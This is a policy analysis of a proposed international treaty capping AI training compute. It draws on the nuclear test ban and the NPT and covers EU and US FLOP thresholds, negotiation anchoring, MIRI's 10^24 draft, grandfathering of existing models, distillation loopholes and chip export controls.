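The nearest AI equivalent of the 1963 treaty would be a limit on pretraining alone. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Developers can also improve a model through post-training, which is further training that sharpens particular skills, and through better algorithms. Suppose the leading state has pretrained a model with 10^27 FLOP, the fast follower has reached 10^25, and a treaty caps pretraining at 10^26. The leader can keep refining a model that the follower may never match in scale. The follower can increase its pretraining tenfold, but then it too has to rely on post-training and better algorithms, applied to a smaller model. It would have good reason to object as China did in 1963.

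The drafts by Aguirre and by Scher and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because they also cover post-training, and the second restricts research on algorithms too. This is like extending the 1963 ban to underground tests. Broader coverage makes a treaty fairer to a follower, but it requires much more of the leader. Compliance would also be harder to check, because an underground explosion produces detectable seismic waves, while a better training algorithm could be a few pages of notes.

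In AI, it is also less clear which side has the better substitute for the restricted activity. By 1963 the United States had carried out 132 underground tests and the Soviet Union two, so the United States would clearly adapt faster. In AI, a follower short of chips has had good reason to learn to get more out of each one. A limit on pretraining might therefore hurt American companies, which have built their plans around huge clusters, more than Chinese ones. Nobody has published evidence that settles this, and the answer would depend partly on whether the follower could still learn from the leader's models.

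A more serious difference is the purpose of the two treaties. Moving tests underground solved most of the fallout problem, because fallout came from testing in the open air. A compute treaty would fail at its main purpose if developers reached dangerous capabilities by another route, even if everyone complied. The test ban was possible because a leader could replace the banned method, but that same ability would make a compute ban much less useful.

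The test ban also worked without France and China, the two states that refused to join. Their 69 atmospheric tests added to fallout that the founders had already cut to a fraction of its former level, and neither country had an arsenal close to the American or Soviet one. Under an AI treaty, China might need a year or less to catch up with a United States that had halted. If the drafters are right about the danger, a single model above the threshold would be enough to cause it, so the United States could not accept a Chinese refusal as Kennedy and Khrushchev did.

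## How 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP shape the numbers negotiators start from

Anyone negotiating an AI treaty would begin with two training-compute thresholds that lawmakers have already used, 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in the United States. These determine which developers must report to a regulator or follow extra safety rules, but don't ban any training. They could still influence a treaty, because people who don't know what a number should be often start from one they have already seen.

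### Where 10^26 came from

Some of the companies that a compute threshold would cover supported the idea early. In May 2023, according to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's leaders suggested a threshold for capability or for resources such as compute, and Microsoft thought a compute threshold might be the best option available.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was the first government measure to set a threshold for training compute. It required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of tests that tried to make the model do dangerous things (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per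 second. A cluster that size has roughly 100,000 H100s and could finish a 10^26 run in about twelve days at full speed.

The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions and keep updating them, and applied 10^26 only until the first set was ready. It gave no reason for the figure. In KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press report from September 2024, people who had drafted such rules called them an imperfect way to separate the best models of the day from the next generation. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the figure arbitrary. It noted that OpenAI's GPT-4, the best-known model of the time, had reportedly used about 2×10^25 FLOP, about a fifth of the order's threshold.

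President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but by then others had copied the number. A California bill, SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, used 10^26 and the same phrase, "integer or floating-point operations". The final version also required that the compute cost more than $100 million. KSL reported in September 2024 that no public model met that test. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, presented this as an advantage, saying the threshold exempted models that evidence showed could not cause critical harm. The governor vetoed the bill, but its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 and kept 10^26, this time counting later fine-tuning as well. New York's RAISE Act uses 10^26, as did an American rule on chip exports, and South Korea appears to have chosen the same figure in the decree implementing its AI Basic Act.

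### How the European figure became 10^25

The European Union nearly chose 10^26 too. On 28 November 2023 Spain, which was chairing the talks among member states, circulated a compromise text for the AI Act. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which contains that text, presumed that a model had "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP. Its definition of a floating-point operation matches the one in the American order, issued four weeks earlier, word for word, so the drafters almost certainly worked from the order.

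Others wanted a much lower threshold. *Position Paper AI Act Trilogue*, by RCG, a research group on global catastrophic risks, suggested starting at 10^24 FLOP, which seven existing models had passed.

The final talks began on 6 December and ended with a deal setting the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. France, Germany and Italy had pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the most general models, but Agence Europe reported that the European Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed.

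No official explanation of the tenfold cut seems to be public, but the draft suggests one. It defined high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. No known model had reached 10^26, so a presumption set there would have missed every model that the definition described. At 10^25, it covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, according to the European Commission's public explanation of the Act.

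The 10^25 FLOP line put little burden on European developers at first. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that, as of July 2024, one developer had officially reported a model above the line (Inflection-2), and estimates put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above it too. American companies made all four. This fits a pattern in which states prefer limits just above their own plans, though nobody has shown that the Europeans chose the number for that reason.

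Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer can contest this, but unless it succeeds, it must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers.

### How many models are above each line

Most leading developers no longer publish their training compute, so a count of known models is only as accurate as the estimates behind it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives estimates for April 2025 and a forecast for the end of 2028. The row for October 2026 is a rough interpolation that assumes steady exponential growth between those dates.

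| Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| October 2026, interpolated | About 60 | About 9 |
| End of 2028, forecast | 165 (90% interval 103–306) | 81 (90% interval 45–148) |

Whether 10^25 FLOP is still a sensible threshold depends on its purpose. A study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommends using a compute threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. By that standard, 10^25 was already too low in April 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly. The EU AI Act allows the Commission to update the threshold but gives no formula for doing so.

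A domestic threshold that picks out the leading models has to rise as those models grow, but a treaty threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve. A negotiator who took 10^25 or 10^26 from domestic law might therefore also expect the treaty threshold to rise, and raising it would defeat the purpose of a ban.

### What experiments on first offers show

Psychologists call the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25 percent for people who saw 10 and 45 percent for those who saw 65.

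First offers have a similar effect in bargaining. In 2001 Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler reported three experiments in which whoever made the first offer usually got the better deal. The advantage disappeared when the other side focused on its opponent's alternatives, the worst price its opponent would accept, or its own target. In 2006 Dan Orr and Chris Guthrie pooled many such experiments and found a correlation of about 0.5 between the opening number and the final price. The effect was weaker when negotiators were experienced or had more information.

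These results are only a loose guide to treaty negotiations, because most of the participants were students bargaining over one price for an hour or so. A government has months, and staff to work out how each number would affect its own developers and its rival's. This kind of preparation removed the advantage of making the first offer in Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiments. But anchors have the most influence when nobody knows the right answer, and nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. A negotiator could calculate quite precisely how a 10^25 threshold would affect developers and still have no independent idea of whether it was safe.

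The European talks offer some evidence from real bargaining over compute. Within a month, the Spanish draft included the American figure and definition, but the figure lasted less than two weeks once negotiators had to agree on which models the rule should cover. So negotiators can start from an existing number and still settle on a different one. But the final figure differed from the American one by only a factor of ten, while the figures in treaty proposals span six orders of magnitude.

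### Numbers that each side expects the other to accept

Thomas Schelling described a different effect in *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960. He asked people to imagine that they had to meet a stranger in New York on a given day without agreeing on a time or place beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Noon's only advantage over other times was that each person expected the other to think of it. Economists call such a choice a focal point.

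Schelling thought that open bargaining often ends at a point where neither side expects the other to retreat further, such as a river, a precedent or a round number. When many possible deals are better than no deal for both sides, each will hold out for as much as it thinks the other will concede. He wrote that a car salesman who works out his lowest price as $2,507.63 is practically begging the buyer to take off the $7.63.

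Anchoring changes what number a negotiator thinks is fair. A focal point can influence even negotiators who think the number is wrong, as long as each expects the other to accept it. Something similar happened in the SALT talks, where the Vladivostok limit of 2,400 strategic delivery vehicles survived Carter's attempt to replace it. But Brezhnev had agreed to that limit himself, whereas neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP as an international limit, so those numbers would have less influence.

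Almost all published thresholds are powers of ten. Exceptions include 2.5×10^25 in Bilge's proposal and 3×10^25 in SB 1047's secondary test for fine-tuned models. The preference for powers of ten makes compromise awkward. Two sides that start at 10^25 and 10^26 could settle near the geometric midpoint, about 3×10^25, but neither has a particular reason to expect the other to stop there. They might find it easier to use both numbers, with licensing above 10^25 and a ban above 10^26.

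Both sides could also expect a number that the leader should refuse. In the invented three-state example, when r is 1.2, the leading state loses from a limit of 10^26 FLOP and gains from one of 10^25. If both sides came to expect 10^26, the talks could fail even though a stricter limit would have succeeded.

People can also agree on a focal number without agreeing on what it counts. The Associated Press report described 10^26 as a speed, "100 septillion calculations each second", but the order meant the total for a whole training run. Experts would not make that mistake, but they disagree about what belongs in the total. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning, and Erben and colleagues want to count all computation that directly contributes to the model's parameters unless a rule excludes it. Two governments could agree on 10^26 and still have to resolve most of the argument over distilled models.

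### Whom each number would help

The effect of either threshold depends first on whether larger training runs are banned or need a licence. A ban above 10^26 FLOP would stop the leading state from repeating its largest runs if American developers have passed that level, as they probably have. A follower whose largest model used 10^25 FLOP could still use ten times as much compute. About 30 models had passed 10^25 by April 2025, so a ban above that level would make the leader cut back further. It would also stop the follower from training anything larger, which a leader worried about its lead might value.

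On existing estimates, a licensing threshold of either 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would burden American developers most. The two DeepSeek models whose training compute Scher and colleagues estimated would have needed a license at a threshold of 10^24 but not at 10^25. Chinese developers may have passed 10^25 since then, which would give their government more reason to prefer 10^26.

If someone proposed banning training above 10^26 FLOP, American negotiators could reasonably reply that the figure was chosen for milder rules. The Biden order required reports above it, and Wiener defended his threshold as a way to exempt existing models. Both could use a somewhat arbitrary figure because a mistake would do a developer little harm, which would not be true of a ban.

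Supporters of a strict ban could answer that governments chose these numbers because they thought danger might begin there. The order applied to "potential" models that could pose a serious security risk, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons, and the EU Act refers to systemic risk. That is a fair reading of the laws' purpose, but neither law states that a model just above the line is dangerous. Critics doubt that any such line has a scientific basis. KSL quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who wrote that compute thresholds as governments had used them were "likely to fail to mitigate risk". Aguirre replied in the same report that compute thresholds were the best measure available and that their faults did not justify doing nothing.

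States that already use a figure would save some work if the treaty used it too, because their regulators would know which companies it covers and their developers would already be keeping the records. European officials would have a particular reason to favor 10^25, since they could present the treaty as their own rule applied worldwide. Legislatures would still have to act, though, because a law that requires reports doesn't give anyone the power to refuse a licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also points out that none of the existing regimes has an independent technical way to check that a developer's reported compute is accurate. A treaty between rivals could not rely on unverified reports.

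The US federal government has had no general compute threshold since January 2025, so its negotiators would not be defending a national law. However, most of the developers they would represent already comply with California's law.

China does not appear to have any law or national standard with a compute figure. In March 2024 a group of Chinese scholars published a draft AI law that would put extra duties on foundation models above "a certain level" of compute, parameters or use, according to Pistillo and colleagues. The draft gives no number, but it suggests that Chinese officials would be familiar with the idea of counting compute. With no domestic figure to protect, they could accept whichever one suited their developers. They might also object to starting from numbers that the EU, the United States and California chose without them, as their predecessors objected to a test ban that three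 other powers had written.

### Do the proposals follow the domestic figures?

If domestic thresholds influence treaty drafters, their proposals should cluster around 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and some do. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 as the start of a licensing regime in both Aguirre's proposal and the one by Miotti and colleagues, and PauseAI proposed the same threshold. Miotti's earlier work may also show this influence. He and Wasil proposed 10^21 in 2023, before the European Union settled on 10^25, but the proposal he co-wrote in 2024 used 10^25. He may have had other reasons for the change, such as wanting a plan that governments would take seriously, though that would also be a form of influence.

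Koopmanschap and Barten report that Aguirre would ban computing clusters faster than 10^20 FLOP per second, which is also the speed above which the Biden order required owners to report a cluster. The match could be a coincidence, since 10^20 is a round number, but it shows how easily a reporting requirement and a ban can end up with the same threshold.

The prohibition thresholds don't cluster in the same way. Of the four in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two are at 10^27 and none is at 10^26. Scholefield and colleagues describe domestic thresholds as a precedent for treaty proposals, but the precedent seems to be mainly for counting compute and much less for any particular number.

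### Why MIRI chose 10^24

The draft by Scher and colleagues, from the technical governance team at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets its ban at 10^24 FLOP for reasons unrelated to domestic law. The team explained in a separate post that it wanted the world to have the most advanced AI possible without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe, and acknowledged that nobody knows where that point is.

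According to the team, scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's training compute and how well it predicts text, don't help much in choosing a threshold. Better text prediction doesn't translate reliably into particular real-world abilities, and the laws hold only if algorithms and data stay the same, while both are improving quickly. The team therefore called its threshold a gamble that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty begins. The draft also requires monitoring above 10^22 FLOP, a second gamble that secret research after that date won't make 10^22 enough.

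The team set the number lower for two reasons. Frontier models already seemed close to some dangerous abilities, since companies had said they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The team also expected one or two years to pass before any treaty took effect, and by then the same compute would produce more capable models. Because of this uncertainty, it compared the world to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead and should brake.

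The analogy supports a low threshold, but it doesn't show that 10^24 is better than 10^23 or 10^25. Choosing among them depends on what the AI given up would have been worth, which the team did not try to measure. The team acknowledged that too low a threshold would waste a great deal of value and said it was not committed to these numbers.

Larger training runs are easier to detect, which was a reason to set a higher threshold, but the team gave this little weight. It noted that a hidden cluster of 16 H100s, the largest its draft would leave unmonitored, would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. One reader doubted that this approach could work for long. If superintelligence needed only 10^20 FLOP, which the reader thought possible, a single H100 could train it in just over a day, and no government could prevent that.

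Another reader objected that 10^24 is far below the figures in European and Californian law. Officials might reply that existing rules don't count such models as frontier models, so people wouldn't take a ban on them seriously. The reader wanted MIRI's proposal to succeed, and suspected that lawmakers had chosen their figures for political feasibility. The team agreed that it had tried to add safety analysis.

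MIRI's threshold of 10^24 FLOP is closer to the European Union's 10^25 than it looks, because the two figures date from different years. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in late 2025 would be about as capable as one trained with 9×10^24 in late 2023, when the European Union settled on its figure. On that assumption, the two lines mark almost the same level of capability. However, a developer above the European line must notify the Commission and manage the risks, while one above MIRI's line must not train the model at all.

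## Models trained before the threshold takes effect

A limit on new training runs does not automatically cover models that developers finished before it began. This might matter little under a ban at 10^27 FLOP, since possibly nobody has passed that level, but it would matter a great deal at 10^24, which 50 to 100 models had already passed by mid-2025. Negotiators would have to decide what the owners of existing models above the threshold could still do with them. Grandfathering is the legal term for exempting whatever existed before a rule took effect.

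Which countries have exempt models also depends on the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are above 10^24, so at that level both China and the United States would have some. Researchers knew of only two models above 10^26 in April 2025, and American companies have probably trained most of the ones trained since. A Chinese government might therefore accept grandfathering at 10^24 but object to it at 10^26.

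### Five ways to treat an existing model

No government has said which rule it would prefer, so the middle column is inference.

| Rule for existing models | States that would gain most | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Use and train them freely | The leading state, which has the strongest ones | The limit would restrain only developers who start from scratch |
| Use them but limit further training | The leading state, though by less | Inspectors must detect fairly small training runs |
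| Register and inspect them | Fast followers, which would learn what the leader has | The leader's secrets may leak |
| Share them | Fast followers and states far behind | Nobody can take a shared model back |
| Withdraw them | States with no strong models, or whose best ones are already public | Nobody can verify that an owner has deleted every copy |

The case for letting owners keep using their existing models depends on those models being safe. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. If a dangerous model already existed, inspectors would have to watch every small cluster able to run it. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Developers have built stronger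 models since, so negotiators would have to make that judgement again.

Inspectors could also check that monitored chips run only approved models, which Barnett mentions as one way to control a dangerous model. That would require a list of approved models, but the draft by Scher and colleagues makes states register their chips and not their existing models.

The treaty's technical body may test models trained under the treaty, but no state gets access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. A leading state could offer paid or free use of its models over the internet and later cut off access. Handing over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would be permanent.

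Withdrawal sounds fairest to a state that owns nothing above the threshold, but it would be the hardest rule to check. The weights of the largest public models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, and would fit on a portable drive, so an owner that had deleted every copy might be unable to convince a rival that it had. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that models with published weights cannot be recalled. DeepSeek publishes its weights, while the strongest American models are mostly closed. If both countries obeyed a withdrawal rule, American companies would have to stop selling their best models while people went on running downloaded Chinese ones.

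### The cap on further training

Scher and colleagues choose the second rule in the table. Existing models stay in use, however much compute went into them, but nobody may train one further in a run of more than 10^23 FLOP. The draft does this by counting any training of a model created before the treaty took effect as post-training. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, has the same two limits and nearly the same wording, so both use the date of entry into force as the cut-off.

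Without a separate cap on further training of existing models, the ban would leave a large gap. If two developers may each do new runs of up to 10^24 FLOP, one that already owns a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can add each run to that model, while one that owns nothing must start from scratch. The cap cuts what the first developer can add per run by a factor of ten, to 10^23 FLOP. It also applies to anyone who has downloaded a public model. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people using such models, but think governments can stop people changing them much.

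Further training can add significant capabilities to an existing model. DeepSeek, for example, made R1, which reasons through problems step by step, by training V3 further. Rounded estimates of the two models' training compute differ by about 10^24 FLOP, which suggests that the extra training used several times as much compute as the draft would allow.

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only this one bans post-training above a fixed amount. Miotti and colleagues would regulate post-training, and Aguirre counts all the compute that went into a model toward its total. If a treaty banned training above 10^24 and counted compute Aguirre's way, no model already above that threshold could be trained further, even to repair faults that users discover. A separate post-training cap of 10^23 leaves room for such repairs.

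The cap applies to each run, so the draft, read literally, would let a developer train an old model a hundred times, using just under 10^22 FLOP each time, without needing approval. Drafters could close this gap by adding up all the training a model has received since the cut-off date. The total would still be hard to check, because a cluster of 16 H100s, which the draft leaves unmonitored, could reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks.

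Old models can also improve without further training. Users may find better ways to prompt them, and some models give better answers when they run for longer. The draft gives its technical body the job of tracking such gains but does not forbid them. These gains would help the leading state most, since it has the most chips to run models on.

### Old models as teachers

A developer can also use an exempt model to build new models below the threshold. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos describe distillation and two related techniques. In kickstarting, a new model imitates an older one while learning the task for itself. In reincarnation, developers reuse what an earlier system learned, such as its strategies or data, instead of training from scratch.

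All three let compute spent on an earlier model replace some of the compute the next one needs. A developer could even train a large model, never release it, and sell a small one distilled from it.

Under a treaty with grandfathering, a large model trained before the threshold took effect would remain legal to use. Its developer could use it to generate training examples for a new model, which is called distillation. The draft by Scher and colleagues permits running the old model and doesn't count its compute towards the new model's total. A developer with a 10^26 FLOP model could therefore use it to teach a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP, while a rival without one would have only its own 10^24. However, runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only approved techniques, and inspectors must see the code and data. The technical body could prohibit distillation from old models by leaving it off the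 approved list, but this would not cover smaller runs.

Pistillo and Villalobos also discuss "adjusted compute", the amount a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without reusing anything. A treaty that applied its threshold to adjusted compute would address distillation directly. But the figure is hypothetical because nobody has done that training run, and two rival governments would have strong reasons to dispute it.

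How long the advantage lasts depends on research into algorithms. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slower rate, a new 10^24 model would match an old 10^26 model after just over four years, and at the faster rate after just over one. If the treaty stopped such research, which is the draft's aim, the new model might never catch up. The research ban that keeps the threshold effective would therefore also preserve the value of the exempt models, and a follower with no exempt models would recognize this disadvantage.

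### Europe's grace period

The EU AI Act already has a transition rule for older models, though it regulates models and does not ban them. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Under Article 111, in the copy published by activeMind.legal, companies that had put a model on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, which gives them two extra years but no permanent exemption. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which appears to show the text as amended in 2026, has the same deadline.

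Changes to an older model are harder to classify. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the official guidelines, further training by the original developer never creates a new model. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP, that threshold is about 7×10^24 FLOP, roughly seventy times the cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

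According to Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, a model and its modified version both get extra time if both came out before August 2025, and neither does if both came out later. If only the original came out before then, the guidelines seem to let its developer keep the later deadline for the modified version, while an outsider who changes the model heavily has to comply at once. In a treaty, the same distinction would favour whichever state's companies built the original models. The draft by Scher and colleagues treats the original developer and the outsider alike.

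The Act uses the date a model went on the market, which anyone can check, while the draft uses the date the developer created it, which only the developer may know if the model is unreleased.

### The rush before the date

If old models stay legal and new ones do not, a developer has a strong reason to finish its largest run before the cut-off. AI developers would know that a treaty was coming, unlike the nuclear powers that tested heavily in 1961 and 1962. A company with 100,000 H100s needs about four to eight months for a run of 10^27 FLOP. MIRI's team expected a treaty to take effect after one or two years, so the company could finish at least one such run after hearing that talks had begun. Barnett warns that states might also stockpile chips in case a ban came.

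A rush to train models before the threshold takes effect could favour the leading state. It could also defeat the treaty's purpose if one of the hurried models turned out to be dangerous.

Developers' incentive to rush out a model before a cut-off depends on how much they gain by doing so. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 two days later, both just after Europe's cut-off. That suggests a two-year delay in paperwork wasn't worth rushing for, although a few releases by one company are weak evidence. Permanent permission to use a model that no competitor may build would be worth far more.

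Negotiators could remove the reward for rushing to finish models before the threshold takes effect by exempting only those finished before a date that had already passed when the talks became public. But developers who had broken no law would then own models without an exemption, and negotiators would have to decide what happened to those models. Since nobody can verify deletion, a milder penalty might work better than requiring it. Models finished after the date could stay in use, but they would have to be registered and nobody could train them further.

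A backdated rule also needs proof of when a developer finished a model. Developers could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each model with the treaty body. This is a short code computed from the weights that reveals nothing about them but would change if anyone altered them. The fingerprint would prove that the model existed by the date of the deposit, and the treaty could treat every model without one as new. The scheme would work only if developers had begun depositing fingerprints before the cut-off date, so governments would have to set it up before then.

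The other answer is for both sides to stop large training runs while they negotiate. The nuclear powers paused testing twice during the test ban talks. The first pause began in 1958 and lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty eight weeks later. A freeze seems to hold best when agreement is already close. An AI freeze would also need some monitoring before any treaty provided for it, because rivals cannot see a training run as they can an atmospheric nuclear test.

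Scher and colleagues sketch a staged path in which the United States and China first make joint declarations, then give each other advance notice of large training runs, and begin negotiating a ban only in the third stage. The notices would reveal a rush to train models before the threshold takes effect, but nothing in the first two stages would stop it.

The rush could continue after the treaty took effect, until inspectors had found the chips. Under the draft's timetable, clusters of 10,000 H100s or more are registered on the first day, those of 1,000 by day 10 and those of 100 by day 100. A cluster of 1,000 would need about 12 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and a cluster of 100 about 117 days, so both would be registered just before they could reach it. But the cap for old models is ten times lower. The cluster of 1,000 could reach that cap in a little over one day and the cluster of 100 in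 12 days, long before they were registered.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off

The closest precedent for grandfathering is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). At least one published plan, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses its name. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the treaty's text, and a committee of eighteen nations negotiated over it in Geneva. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970.

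The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. Every other member promises never to acquire them and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify this.

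The NPT's cut-off date had passed eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so no state could qualify by rushing to test a weapon. The cut-off also depended on a nuclear test, which other countries could detect. Israel, which historians think assembled its first weapons at about that time, did not qualify because it had not openly tested one. France and China did qualify, although both refused to join until 1992. China had denounced the test ban as an attempt to preserve a monopoly, but the NPT gave it privileged status because its first test came 26 months before the cut-off.

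The NPT had no equivalent of a cap on further training. The five nuclear-weapon states it recognized could keep testing and building, and the number of warheads in the world rose from roughly 38,000 in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986.

### India's objection

India helped shape the negotiations as one of the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee. In 1965 the United Nations General Assembly asked for a treaty with "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear states. India argued that the final text did not meet this standard. It stopped new countries from getting nuclear weapons but let the existing five build more, and it imposed inspections only on the countries without them. It also barred non-nuclear members from setting off nuclear explosions, even for peaceful purposes such as excavation. India abstained when the General Assembly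 endorsed the text in June 1968, and it has never signed.

India also had a more practical concern about China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later. Under the cut-off date, China would be permanently recognized as a nuclear-weapon state, while India would have to give up the same weapon without a guarantee of protection it considered reliable. In 1974 India exploded a device it called peaceful, and in 1998 it openly tested weapons. That year Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in an essay that called the treaty system "nuclear apartheid".

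India's principles and its security interest both gave it reason not to sign, so nobody can tell whether a fairer treaty would have won its signature. But most other states accepted the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty now has 191 members, and only four countries outside the original five have nuclear weapons today: India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In 1963 Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Scher and colleagues note that people generally credit the treaty with keeping the number down, but Scher and colleagues think even one failure in AI could be as dangerous as a nuclear war.

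The threshold in a compute treaty would determine which states were excluded because they missed the cutoff, as India was under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the treaty banned training above 10^24 FLOP but exempted existing models, China would have exempt models, while states that had hoped to train their first model above that limit would be excluded. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, China might be excluded too.

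### What the treaty promised in return

The non-nuclear states received two main promises in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article IV recognises every member's right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits members to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

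The nuclear suppliers kept the first promise in part. Many members without weapons run large nuclear power programmes, and Japan enriches its own uranium, a process that can also produce material for bombs. But India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of enrichment technology and plutonium extraction equipment. Developing countries complained that this broke Article IV. In 2008 the group exempted India from its rule against supplying countries that do not accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. This gave India much of the trade that the treaty had offered as a reward for joining, while letting it keep its weapons.

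Iran claimed that Article IV gave it the right to enrich uranium. The Security Council ordered it to stop in 2006, after the IAEA found that it had hidden nuclear work from inspectors. A deal in 2015 allowed limited enrichment, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Supporters of these measures reply that Article IV protects only members that keep their promise not to seek weapons.

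The draft by Scher and colleagues makes a similar offer, with a similar limit from the start. Members' purchases of AI chips would normally be approved, while non-members should expect refusal. But any sale of chipmaking machines, even between members, would need the consent of both the United States and China. The drafters fear that a country might join, build a chip industry and leave, much as nuclear suppliers feared what a country could do with an enrichment plant.

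The nuclear powers have done worse on Article VI. The number of warheads has fallen to about 12,000, but much of that reduction followed the end of the Cold War, and China has been building more. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the nuclear powers must conclude disarmament talks as well as hold them, but they have not done so. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. In 2017 frustrated non-nuclear states wrote their own treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined.

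Article VI of the NPT sets no deadline, and the non-nuclear states gave up their best means of enforcing it. The treaty was due to run for 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely in return for commitments that included a ban on all nuclear tests, which is still not in force.

States without exempt AI models would have even less leverage under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The draft has no expiry date, and only the members of its executive council, initially the United States and China, can amend it. A state can leave the NPT on three months' notice, but to leave the draft treaty it would have to wait a year and either hand over its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment or let inspectors disable them.

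The draft contains no equivalent of the NPT's Article VI, and a promise by the leading states to give up their old models would be hard to enforce. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons before joining the NPT in 1991, and inspectors checked its account by comparing the uranium it had produced with the uranium it still held. Inspectors could not use this method to find hidden copies of a model, because copying a model uses up nothing they could measure.

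## Chip export controls and China's interest in a shared limit

The treaty terms China would accept depend partly on how well it expects to do without a treaty, and that depends largely on chips. American companies design most of the best AI chips, and the US government decides which of them China may buy. If export controls keep Chinese developers well behind, Beijing has a reason to want a limit that stops American developers from pulling further ahead. If Chinese developers can get enough chips anyway, they would give up more by accepting the same limit and benefit less from it.

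### The controls in late 2026

The H200 is the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under an American licence. It calculates about as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Washington eased its controls on the H200 while the two governments were calming their trade conflict, and China suspended its own controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November 2026, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s since. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that they were trying to develop their own chips and were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

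Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries' data centres. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had advised that they did not cover selling computing capacity, according to a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

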